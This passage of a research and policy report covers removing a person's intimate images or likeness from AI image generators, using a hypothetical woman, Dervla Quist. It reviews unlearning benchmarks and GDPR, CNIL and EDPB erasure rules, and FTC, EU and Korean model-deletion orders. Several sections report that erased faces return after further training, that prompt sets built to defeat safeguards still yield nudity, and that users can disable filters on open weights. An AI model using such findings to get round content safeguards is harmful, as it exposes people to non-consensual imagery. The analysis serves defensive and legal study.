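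Their tests of 13 methods fit this. STEREO erased the target for 99.8% of direct prompts, and the model almost never produced it in response to indirect prompts, such as a request for a jockey at a racetrack. But STEREO preserved only 18.0% of related things. SEOT preserved 85.1% of them, but the model still produced the target for 24.5% of the indirect prompts. STEREO did the least damage when erasing castles, which overlap little with other things, and the most when erasing dogs.

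Wang and colleagues tested objects and animals, so faces may behave differently. The best evidence on faces, from Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, is more encouraging. They erased eight celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose four similar people for each, such as Emma Stone and Natalie Portman for Scarlett Johansson. Their method doesn't change the weights. As the model processes the prompt, the method measures how strongly each word points to the target and subtracts about that much.

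Faces generated from the same prompt with and without the change had an average similarity of 0.160 for the erased celebrities and 0.760 for the similar ones. On 10,000 ordinary captions, image quality fell only slightly. Of the seven methods compared, this one best balanced erasing the target with preserving other people's likenesses.

Some of this success may come from broken images. The software found no face in 20.8% of the erased celebrities' images, and the comparison left those out. *TEA* (2026), which tests the erasure of up to ten celebrities at once, warns that an image without a face normally counts as a successful erasure. Its method still drew a face at least 96.8% of the time. Shivam and colleagues also worked from faces that the original model drew, not real photographs, and that model already drew some of the celebrities inconsistently.

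Developers would need to erase far more than eight people. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities at once while preserving others. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) compares several methods on 50 celebrities and finds that two of the methods designed to resist attacks severely degraded other images. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes the same problem with two more methods.

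The tests on faces all used celebrities, whom the model can usually draw well enough for researchers to measure the difference erasure makes. For most private people there is little to erase. Erasing a name may also harm others, because many women share a name like "Anna Murphy" and prompts about all of them would be affected.

A few researchers have tried to erase a person from models that work from a supplied photo. Such a model first converts the photo into a list of numbers that describes the face. *IREU* (2026) retrains the part that does this conversion, so that photos of one chosen person no longer produce that person's face while other people's photos work as before. *PIU* (2026) attempts something similar and calls the area "largely underexplored". This is the only kind of unlearning that addresses what the patient did with Quist's clinic portrait, but the operator of the nudify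 site would have to be willing to use it and would need a photo of her. It would also do nothing if the software replaced only her clothes, because her face would never pass through the model.

### Whether removal survives further training

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that erasure with their method, ESD, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests contradict this. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then trained the models further on pictures of other celebrities. They used face-recognition software to check how often the models still drew the erased people when given their names.

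| Method | Recognized after erasure | Recognized after further training |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

The faces in this experiment came back although nobody was trying to restore them. None of the new pictures showed the erased people, and hobbyists routinely do this kind of training to improve a model. Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, some of an erased concept must return whenever the new training overlaps with it at all. If a developer erased Quist's likeness and published the weights, someone who had never heard of her could restore it by accident.

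UCE is an exception. It calculates a direct change to the weights that connect the prompt to the image, so that a name leads to something general, such as "a person". The method seems to suit names, which are specific words. It was much less effective against violence, hate and similar content, which users can request in many different ways. After erasure, software still flagged 65% of the images from such prompts.

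Even for UCE, the test covers only further training on unrelated pictures, and people who want to recover an erased face can do more than that. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) finds that erasure methods that withstand written prompts have serious weaknesses against other kinds of input. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) suggests that methods differ because some destroy the learned information, while others only steer the model away from it, so it can still be recovered.

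### The case against unlearning, and for doing it anyway

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever give full legal compliance. Their group includes people who developed the methods, among them David Bau, who worked on concept erasure with Gandikota, and Nicolas Papernot, who worked on sharding with Bourtoule. They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does:

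- **Suppression does not replace removal.** If a law requires a developer to delete training data, hiding the output may not be enough.
- **Removal does not guarantee suppression.** The model can generate something similar from what it learned elsewhere, and nobody can say exactly which pictures a developer would have to delete to prevent it.
- **A model is not the same as its outputs.** A user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Someone who uploads a photo of Quist gives the model a face that it never learned or has since forgotten.
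- **Outputs are not the same as their uses.** An ordinary portrait of Quist looks harmless to any safeguard, but an abuser can upload it to a nudify site.
- **Unlearning has side effects.** It can change other outputs in ways that are hard to predict.

The first two points are hard to dispute, and the experiments on similar faces and further training support the last. But they are reasons not to rely on unlearning alone, and Bogen and colleagues accept that it can have limited benefits. They ask judges and policymakers to expect reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results. What regulators accept when someone exercises an erasure right is a separate question.

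How much a partial method helps depends on how many times the abuser tries. Suppose a prompt produces Quist's photograph once in 10 attempts, and unlearning reduces this to once in 10,000. Someone who generates 500 images would almost certainly have succeeded before and now has about a 5% chance, but someone who generates 50,000 still has a 99% chance. Many abusers probably belong to the first group, since they use whatever app is easiest, and unlearning would make them much less likely to succeed. Unlearning also costs far less than retraining, so a developer can do it within days of a complaint.

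This seems a good reason to use partial methods on closed models, where the company can limit the number of attempts, ban users who keep trying, and repeat the erasure after every update. The case is much weaker for open weights, because those controls don't exist and people who modify the model may undo the erasure without noticing.

### How output filters work, and what they need to know

Some filters check the prompt before the model runs, and others check the finished picture before the user sees it. The second kind is often a trained model that estimates how likely a picture is to show something forbidden.

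To block a particular person, a filter must be able to recognize them. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company could remove every trace of Spider-Man from its generator and still need a filter that can recognize him. For Quist, the company would have several options, and all but one would require it to keep information about her.

A filter could block Dervla Quist's name. This needs only text, but it fails if someone types an old caption that doesn't include her name, and it would also block requests about other people with the same name. The filter could instead compare each new picture with a stored digital fingerprint of the 2019 photograph. That could catch close copies, but copies from image models often change the details, and a new fake would not match at all.

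A face filter would cover more. The company would use photos of Quist to create a numerical description of her face, then block any sexual picture with a similar enough face. It would have to choose a similarity threshold, and a lower one catches more fakes but blocks more pictures of other people. Suppose a service makes 10 million pictures a day, applies the filter to all of them, and wrongly matches one in 100,000 to a given person. The filter would wrongly block 100 pictures a day to protect one person, and about a million, or a tenth of the total, to protect 10,000 people. Applying it only to sexual pictures would greatly reduce that number.

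The last option is to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photo, or to refuse all nudity. This requires no information about Quist and protects people who don't know they are at risk. Of the four filters, only this one would have stopped the patient at her clinic without Quist first asking for protection. It depends on software that detects nudity, which misses some nude images and flags some that aren't.

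All these filters work only if the person running the model leaves them on. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a simple filter for explicit images, but the filter was a separate piece of public code, and Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily disable it. Users who run the model themselves can also disable any other method that works while the model is generating. Shivam and colleagues say their method is for companies that host a model and does not resist tampering by people who control the software.

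### Comparison by situation

This table applies the methods to Quist's four situations. It assumes that the developer retrains or unlearns before anyone else gets the weights, since neither method changes a copy that someone has already downloaded.

| Situation | Retraining without her pictures | Unlearning | Filter on a hosted service | If the abuser has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized picture | Removes it, if the developer finds every copy | Usually stops the copy in short tests | Can block the caption or close copies | Retraining holds; unlearning may not; filters fail |
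| Learned likeness | Works only if most of her pictures go | Can suppress her name, with some risk to similar faces | Can block her name or face | Erased likeness may return; filters fail |
| Person-specific adapter | No effect | Little effect, because the adapter supplies her face again | Can block the result if the host runs the adapter | Nothing stops it |
| Supplied photo | No effect | Early research only, and needs a photo of her | Can refuse to undress people in photos | Nothing stops it |

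Removing nudity from the general model would make all four harder, because the model supplies the body in the last two. Developers have tried to do this through both retraining and unlearning. Gandikota and colleagues gave several models 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained from scratch on filtered data, still produced 417, and version 1.4 with nudity erased produced 134.

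The cheaper method therefore did better than the more expensive one on these prompts, perhaps because the filtering missed many pictures. Shivam and colleagues cut the rate of nudity on the ordinary prompts from 17.8% to 0.47%, but on four sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, between 4% and 17% of the images still contained it. With open weights, people can also train nudity back into the model, as the man from Quist's cycling club could before he loads his adapter.

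## What happens when a person asks for erasure from a model

The GDPR lets Dervla Quist ask a company to erase her 2019 photograph from its training set and, if the model contains her personal data, from the model too. Deleting a file from a training set is fairly routine. Regulators accept a robust filter instead of erasure from the model when retraining would cost too much. Her request could therefore succeed while the pattern that produces the photograph stays in the weights.

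### Finding the responsible company

The request has to go to the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data. One photograph can have several controllers. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, a developer that hires a firm to collect pictures from the web on its instructions is normally the controller. If the developer instead uses a dataset that someone else has already compiled, that party is responsible for the collection and the developer for the training. Quist may have to write to both, and also to any company that has built its own model from the developer's.

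Being outside the EU does not by itself allow a developer to ignore an erasure request, because the GDPR also covers companies that offer services to people in the EU.

An AI product can display a person's picture even if its model hasn't memorized it. A chatbot may find Quist's clinic portrait through a web search and edit it, although its model has learned nothing about her. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) warns about confusing a product with its model, and advises companies to tell people whether they interpreted a request as being about the training data or the model. Quist should ask the nudify site to delete the uploaded portrait and the fake, which are both ordinary files.

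### Proving that the company has the picture

The company may first reply that it cannot tell which data relates to the person asking. Article 11 of the GDPR allows this reply if the company doesn't need to identify the people in its data and can show that it is unable to. That will often be true of a training set. The company does not have to keep names, faces or web addresses just to answer later requests, nor does it have to keep the training set.

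Quist can overcome this reply by supplying information that identifies her. CNIL mentions an image, a username and the address of the web page. The address of the old forum post would suit her best, because a company that kept its list of addresses could search that list without anyone looking at the photograph. Otherwise she might have to send the nude itself to strangers. If the company is willing to fingerprint its training set, she could instead send a digital fingerprint of the photograph, which she can calculate on her own computer. The company may use what she sends only to handle her request, and may demand proof that the data is hers only if it has reasonable doubts.

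Finding the photograph in the model is harder. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models have a standard procedure for querying the model about a person. A developer can also ask the person for prompts she thinks will make the model output her data. Quist would suggest her name and the old caption.

A few tests that don't produce the photograph would be weak evidence that the model can't produce it. If a prompt produces the photograph once in 1,000 attempts on average, the company would have to generate about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company that stopped after 20 would miss it 98% of the time.

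If the tests find memorized data, the company must confirm this. If the person asked for a copy of their data, the company should also send examples of the outputs that contain it. For Quist, those examples would be newly generated nude images of herself, so she may prefer to ask for a written description. If the tests can neither confirm nor exclude memorization, CNIL wants the company to say so. A company that still has the training set should confirm that it trained on her data and that the model may have retained it.

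No such tests are necessary for the adapter that the man from Quist's cycling club made, because its purpose is to depict her.

### The grounds for erasure

Article 17 requires erasure only on certain grounds, and two of them fit the 2019 photograph.

One is an objection under Article 21. Private companies that scrape the web for training data usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent but fails if people's interests outweigh the company's. Anyone whose data a company uses on this basis can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using the data and erase it, unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Quist's reason is that a former partner published a nude picture of her without permission. It is hard to imagine a compelling ground for a developer to keep that picture in a training set.

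The other ground is that the company used the photograph unlawfully from the start. Under the EDPB draft, whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest depends partly on what people reasonably expect. People who put their own data on an open website are more likely to expect scraping than people whose data someone else posted, and a site's technical barriers against scraping also matter. In one of the draft's examples, a developer gathers voice recordings to build a voice generator, does nothing to protect them or limit misuse, and so cannot rely on legitimate interest. An authority could easily reason the same way about a developer that gathers images of faces and bodies to build an image generator.

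A nonprofit that compiles datasets might invoke the scientific research exception, which applies if erasure would seriously impair the research. Removing one address from a list of billions would hardly do that.

### Whether an intimate image is special category data

Quist's case would be stronger if the photograph belonged to the "special categories" of Article 9, which include data about a person's health, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

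A recording of a sexual act clearly concerns someone's sex life, and a picture of a couple in bed may reveal their sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice read these categories broadly in 2022, when it held that they include information from which others can infer a person's orientation, such as the name of a spouse. It is less certain that they cover a simple nude photograph, because nudity is not always sexual. Quist's lawyer would have to argue that the context makes her photograph sexual, because she shared it only with a partner and he posted it on a forum where people viewed it as sexual material.

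Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can uniquely identify someone. The newspaper pictures from which a model learned a likeness and the Instagram pictures used to train the adapter therefore normally fall outside Article 9, which covers special category data. Fake nudes are harder to classify. They contain no true information about anyone's sex life, but information can be personal data even if it is false.

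If the 2019 photograph falls under Article 9, the developer would struggle to find an exception. Quist never gave explicit consent, and the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" doesn't fit a picture that somebody else posted. She can then request erasure on a ground that CNIL specifically mentions, which is that the company holds sensitive data about her and no exception justifies it.

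If an authority decided that a plain nude is not special category data, Quist could still object under Article 21. The photograph's sensitivity would also still affect what the company has to do to its model, because CNIL's examples of harmful data include a false accusation of a crime, whatever its category.

### Retraining or a filter

CNIL describes two main ways to answer a request that concerns a model. Retraining without the person's data is the most effective, because it removes the data from the model itself. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company can instead filter the system's output, provided it shows that the filter works well and that users cannot get around it.

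To decide what is proportionate, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm if it were disclosed against the practical difficulty of complying, the cost of computing and staff, and the effect on the environment. When it first issued these recommendations, in *AI and GDPR* (2025), CNIL said that cost or technical impossibility could sometimes justify refusing a request altogether.

Two of its examples have different outcomes. In one, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase them from it. The developer may in principle refuse, because the model correctly describes the public roles of such people and retraining would be very expensive. In the other, a model for insurance companies has been trained on real claims, and a man discovers that certain questions make it output the financial settlement of his claim. The company must in principle offer a solution,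 even though he never objected to being in the training set.

| | Public figure | Insurance claimant | Quist's memorized photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes out | Accurate facts about a public role | A private financial settlement | A nude posted without consent |
| Public interest in it | Yes | None apparent | None |
| Cost of retraining | Very high | Not specified | Very high for a large general model |
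| Result | The developer may refuse | The company must offer a solution | Probably a filter now and removal at the next training |

The last column applies CNIL's factors and is not a ruling. The photograph is more sensitive than an insurance settlement, so a flat refusal would be hard to defend. But the cost of retraining a large generator is still a good argument against doing it immediately for one person. That argument weakens as requests accumulate, because one retraining can serve them all. If 300 people shared a training run of 150,000 GPU-hours, each request would account for 500 GPU-hours. The argument mostly doesn't apply to small models. A company that fine-tuned an existing model on a few thousand pictures can repeat that step cheaply, and a site that hosts an adapter of Quist only has to delete a file.

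CNIL prefers filters that apply a general rule over filters that rely on a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. For text, a general rule might detect names and replace them. The closest equivalent for pictures is probably to refuse nude images of real people. A blacklist has to be secure, and the developer should check whether the filter's behavior reveals who is on it. If a generator refused "Dervla Quist" but accepted every similar name, a curious user could guess that she had asked for protection and look for the reason.

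CNIL's condition that users must not be able to bypass the filter matters most for open weights. The filter is part of the system around the model, and CNIL expects the developer to ensure that whoever runs the model applies it. Nobody can ensure this once strangers have the weights. A filter would then fail CNIL's condition, and the developer would have to retrain the model or find an unlearning method that survives further training. This is probably Quist's best argument for changing the weights themselves, although the change would help only with versions the developer releases afterward.

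CNIL also tells companies to keep up with research, because they may later have to grant requests that they can refuse now. Its guidance doesn't bind Ireland's Data Protection Commission, to which Quist would normally complain.

### The deadline and the other holders

The company has to respond as soon as possible and within one month at the latest. It can take two more months if the request is complex or if it has received many requests, but it has to tell the person about the extension within the first month. If a request arrives on December 7, 2026, the response would be due by January 7, 2027, or by March 7 with the full extension. That is slow compared with the 48 hours the US Act gives platforms to remove a posted picture.

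Training a large model may take more than three months, so CNIL lets a company collect requests, retrain periodically, and use a filter until the next training. In practice, the company needs a working safeguard by the three-month deadline but can retrain the model later.

Under Article 19, a company that erases data must notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Quist can ask the company who they are. If the compiler of a dataset removes her photograph, it should notify the developers it gave the dataset to. Article 17 also requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it that the person wants copies erased.

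A company that knows its customers can meet these duties most easily. CNIL suggests distributing data through interfaces that the company controls, or at least logging downloads. Developers can use license terms to pass erasures on, supply an updated model and require customers to use only the current version. They should also encourage anyone with an older version to delete it. Someone who downloaded open weights anonymously may never receive the notice.

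### When the company refuses

A company that refuses an erasure request must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court. Two complaints about ChatGPT show how such disputes can unfold, though both concern false text rather than images.

In April 2024, a public figure complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for them. OpenAI had declined to correct or erase the date. It said it could block information in response to the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about them too. Ireland's authority took over the complaint that September and said in March 2025 that it was still handling it. That same month, Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained to Norway's authority that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer of his own children and had mixed this with true details about his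 family. He asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

OpenAI's objection about overblocking has some force when the person is a politician, since voters have an interest in asking about politicians. It would be much weaker in Quist's case, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for an image generator to respond to her name, though other women named Dervla Quist might.

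In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority set conditions for lifting its temporary ban on ChatGPT. One was that OpenAI give people, including those who had never used the chatbot, a way to have false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI offered a way to request erasure and said it could not yet correct the errors. The authority let the service resume without requiring proof that any data had been removed from the model's weights.

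Authorities have also addressed image generators together. On February 23, 2026, after the Grok episode, 61 of them signed the EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions.) The signatories, who include the Irish, French and British authorities, set out four expectations for organizations that develop or use such systems:

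- robust safeguards against misuse of personal information and the generation of intimate images without consent
- transparency about what the system can do, its safeguards, acceptable uses and the consequences of misuse
- an effective and accessible way to request the removal of harmful content, with a rapid response
- stronger safeguards and clear information for children

The third expectation resembles a takedown procedure for pictures. The statement does not mention weights, retraining or unlearning. It is not binding, though its signatories can enforce their own laws. Its emphasis on safeguards is right for people whose photos a stranger has uploaded to a nudify tool, because safeguards in the system can prevent those fakes and erasure from the weights cannot.

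### A duty to delete what nobody can easily delete

The EDPB draft acknowledges that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, and treats this as one of the main consequences of scraping for the people concerned. More serious consequences make it harder for a developer to rely on legitimate interest.

For special category data, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice about search engines. One applicant wanted Google to remove a link to a satirical video about her supposed intimate relationship with a mayor. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine has to check a result when the person concerned asks, but does not have to check the whole web in advance.

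The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover a developer that picked up sensitive data incidentally, if the developer's activity is sufficiently similar to a search engine's and it could not readily have detected the data beforehand. The developer must also take at least these measures:

1. Before collecting data, it defines precise criteria, applies filters and leaves out kinds of websites that typically contain sensitive data.
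2. After collecting it, the developer deletes any sensitive data from the dataset as soon as it finds it. It must also delete data on request if the request plausibly indicates that Article 9 covers the data.
3. While building the model, it works to prevent extraction, tests the model against attacks and adds output filters.
4. Once the system is in use, it monitors what comes out. If sensitive data appears, the developer immediately blocks it, and in the longer term considers unlearning.

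The second measure helps Quist because she needs only a plausible indication, and the forum post's address with a short explanation should be enough. The first could matter even more, because a developer that deliberately scraped pornography sites would find it hard to call the sexual images it collected incidental. Without the search-engine reasoning, the ban in Article 9 applies in full.

Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs criticize the draft on the firm's blog, Privacy World. They argue that the EDPB admits developers cannot know everything they collect and cannot remove what a model has learned, but then sets duties as if they could do both. In their view, filters do not reduce the intrusion because the data is still in the weights. They also reject the comparison with search engines, because a search engine can remove a result for one person on request, and the removal can be verified, whereas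 a developer can only filter a model's output. They conclude that the draft really requires a good record of diligence and that the EDPB should say so.

The point about diligence is fair, and it affects what Quist could prove. If the duty is to take reasonable measures, a developer could meet it and still have a model that reproduces her photograph. But the claim that filters do not reduce the intrusion goes too far for intimate images. Most of the harm comes from people seeing and sharing the picture, so a filter that reliably prevents this protects her, though not completely.

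Search engines also differ less from generators in this respect than the critics suggest. When a search engine removes a result for someone's name, the page stays online and other search terms may still find it. A filter on a hosted generator does something similar. They differ mainly in precision, since a search engine has to block one known address and a filter has to recognize many variations of a picture. The comparison fails for open weights, because a developer can't control the copies people have downloaded, whereas a search engine always controls its own index.

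The EDPB may still change the draft before adopting a final version.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon write a version of this compromise into the GDPR. The Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify several digital laws, would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training incidentally. According to LexBlog (2025), a company would have to try to avoid collecting such data, remove what remains in its datasets, and prevent the system from disclosing it in outputs. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a summary of its joint opinion with the EDPS, the regulators welcome the aim but ask for a clearer scope. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they also accept that developers cannot always avoid collecting some sensitive data.

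EU member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under their text, a company that finds sensitive data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and prevent it from reaching third parties (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

For a hosted model, this would give a legal basis for what regulators already tolerate, and Quist could no longer argue that the mere presence of her photograph in the weights breaches Article 9. For open weights, the words about third parties could help her, because a developer that published a model known to contain her photograph would arguably be passing the photograph to everyone who downloaded the model. The text would then give developers a reason to remove such pictures before release, or not to publish the weights.

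The member states would also confirm that companies can train on ordinary personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. People would keep the right to object, which Cornelißen says would apply whatever the legal basis. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and dismisses the right to object as a safeguard because the GDPR already contains it. That is correct for training based on legitimate interest, so Quist would gain nothing there. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, so she would keep the definition her request depends on.

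None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

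## Orders to delete a whole model, and copies already downloaded

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a trained model. To benefit from one, Dervla Quist would have to prove only that the company broke the law by training on her 2019 photograph, not that anyone can get the photograph out of the model. But regulators have mostly used these orders against specialized models, and it would be hard to justify destroying a large image generator over one photograph. An order also binds only the parties to the case, so people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them.

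### The Everalbum order

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group users' photos by the people in them. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC alleged that the company had deceived users by telling them that face recognition was off unless they turned it on, when for most of them it was on and they could not turn it off. The FTC alleged that the company had also deceived users by promising to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts and then keeping the photos.

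Everalbum had meanwhile taken millions of face images from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used the result to develop face recognition technology that it also sold to other businesses. Those businesses never received the photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- all face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) made from the photos of users who had not expressly consented
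- any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos

The last two items are numbers rather than pictures. *The Deletion Remedy*, a study of these orders by the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), quotes the final version, which covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. That wording avoids the dispute about what weights contain, because any model trained partly on a user's photo had to be deleted, even if nobody could ever recover the photo from it.

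Everalbum's models recognized faces rather than generating them, so an order to delete an image generator would be a new step for the FTC, although nothing in the wording rules it out.

The legal basis is broad and largely untested. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and section 13(b) lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction. Neither section mentions models. Companies have settled, so when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on whether the FTC can order model deletion. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not let the agency recover money for past violations. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that ruling because it involves no payment and prevents future use.

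Everalbum lied to its own users, but the developer that collected Quist's photograph from a forum had never promised her anything. The FTC would therefore have to argue that the practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The injury from a leaked nude fits the first two parts well. On the third, the developer would point to what people gain from a model trained on the open web.

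### The FTC's later orders, and its retreat

The FTC first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target political advertising. After the Everalbum order, the FTC issued more against the former Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo and others. The most recent orders Wilf-Townsend lists, from January 2025, are against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which traded in location data.

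The FTC's 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is probably the most useful precedent for abusive images. Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as criminals, so much of the harm came from how the company used the system, not just from how it got the data. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the customer photos and any models derived from them.

The agency has not always ordered companies to delete their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and using them to train voice recognition. Amazon had to stop using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but it could keep the models it had already trained.

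The FTC does not appear to have issued a new model deletion order in 2026. On March 30 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The facts resemble Everalbum's, but the settlement required no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained available.

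According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the 3 million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. It had obtained the photos 12 years earlier, so it may have used the models for years before deleting them.

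Two other FTC decisions suggest the same. The agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a sign of caution about products with both lawful and unlawful uses. Every general image generator fits that description. In 2026 the agency also settled with the location data company Kochava on weaker terms than it had imposed on a similar company two years earlier, according to a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation. But the FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June it required an education company to delete data it did not need after a breach that exposed 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

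### European powers and a Korean order

European data protection authorities can also order a company to erase a model. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said an authority can fine the company, temporarily restrict what it does with the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It can do this without waiting for a complaint.

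Unlike the FTC's wording, the EU rules include a proportionality test. An authority considers the risks to the people concerned, how serious the violation was, how much personal data was involved, and what is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. Erasing a whole large generator because it memorized one photograph would therefore be a last resort.

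The EDPB also considered a company that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the company can prove the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect that operation. An authority can still act against the original training. Suppose a developer scraped Quist's photograph without a legal basis, trained on it, and then removed every recoverable trace. The authority could fine the developer, but the training on her photograph would not make it unlawful to keep using the model.

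The FTC's wording would give the opposite result, because the model would still have been developed partly from unlawful data. The European rule suits Quist well enough if she wants nobody to see the photograph. It does less to deter developers, who can collect data unlawfully and clean the model later, although they would have to prove that the cleaning worked.

South Korea has gone further in practice. Between 2019 and 2024, the payment company Kakao Pay sent data about some 40 million users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay used Kakao Pay data to build a model that predicted whether Apple App Store customers had enough money to pay. The Korean data protection authority fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model "to address the root cause of violations" (PIPC, 2025). IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes this as the point when model deletion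 became real there, after a 2021 case had confirmed that Korean privacy law covers AI training data.

*Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that Kakao Pay challenged its own penalty and lost in June 2026. The Seoul court ruled that users had not agreed to this use of their data, but it did not review the order against Alipay. The Alipay model also had a single purpose and relied on data that Kakao Pay should never have sent, so the case gives little guidance on a general model trained on millions of pictures, only a few of them unlawful.

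### When destruction is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because one unlawful item is enough to require deleting a model. The article accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the cases so far, where the models seem to have depended heavily on the unlawful data, but objects to applying the same rule to very large models. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text reportedly used to train GPT-4. The rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model if its use of those works, or even of a single 500-word blog post, had been unlawful.

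FTC officials have compared deletion to disgorgement, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. But disgorgement covers only profit from the wrongdoing. Wilf-Townsend also worries that in private lawsuits, a person with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

Supporters of deletion answer that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that losing a model would deter them more. They have a point, since it's hard to set a large enough fine when nobody knows what the data was worth to the company. But this argument justifies only a penalty somewhat larger than the harm, and a rule with no upper limit on the penalty would also punish developers who had taken great care.

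Wilf-Townsend would have judges and regulators ask four questions:

1. How much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data? If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate.
2. How blameworthy was the defendant? A company that knowingly broke the law deserves less protection than one that relied in good faith on somebody else's dataset.
3. Who would suffer more, the defendant if the model is destroyed or the plaintiff if it survives? The interests of other people count too.
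4. Would a less destructive measure work well enough?

The third question draws on cases about buildings. When someone unknowingly builds slightly over a neighbor's boundary and removal would be very expensive, courts have usually refused to order demolition and made the builder pay for the land instead. However, courts do not treat the two sides as equals, because the builder broke the law, and they often order removal when the hardship is less one-sided.

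This table applies the four questions to three kinds of model. The answers are an interpretation of Wilf-Townsend's test, because no court has applied it to intimate images.

| Question | General model that memorized Quist's photograph | Nudification model | Adapter trained on pictures of Quist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from unlawful data | Almost none | Depends on whose pictures trained it | Nearly all, if using her pictures was unlawful |
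| Blame | Low at first, higher if the developer ignores her complaint | High, because the operator built it for this | High if its maker wanted nudes of her |
| Hardship | Deletion hurts the developer and all its users | Little lawful use to lose | The maker loses one small file |
| Lesser measure | A filter, if the developer hosts the model | Refusing to undress people would end the service anyway | None that binds someone who has the file |
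| Likely result | Keep the model, with safeguards | Delete | Delete |

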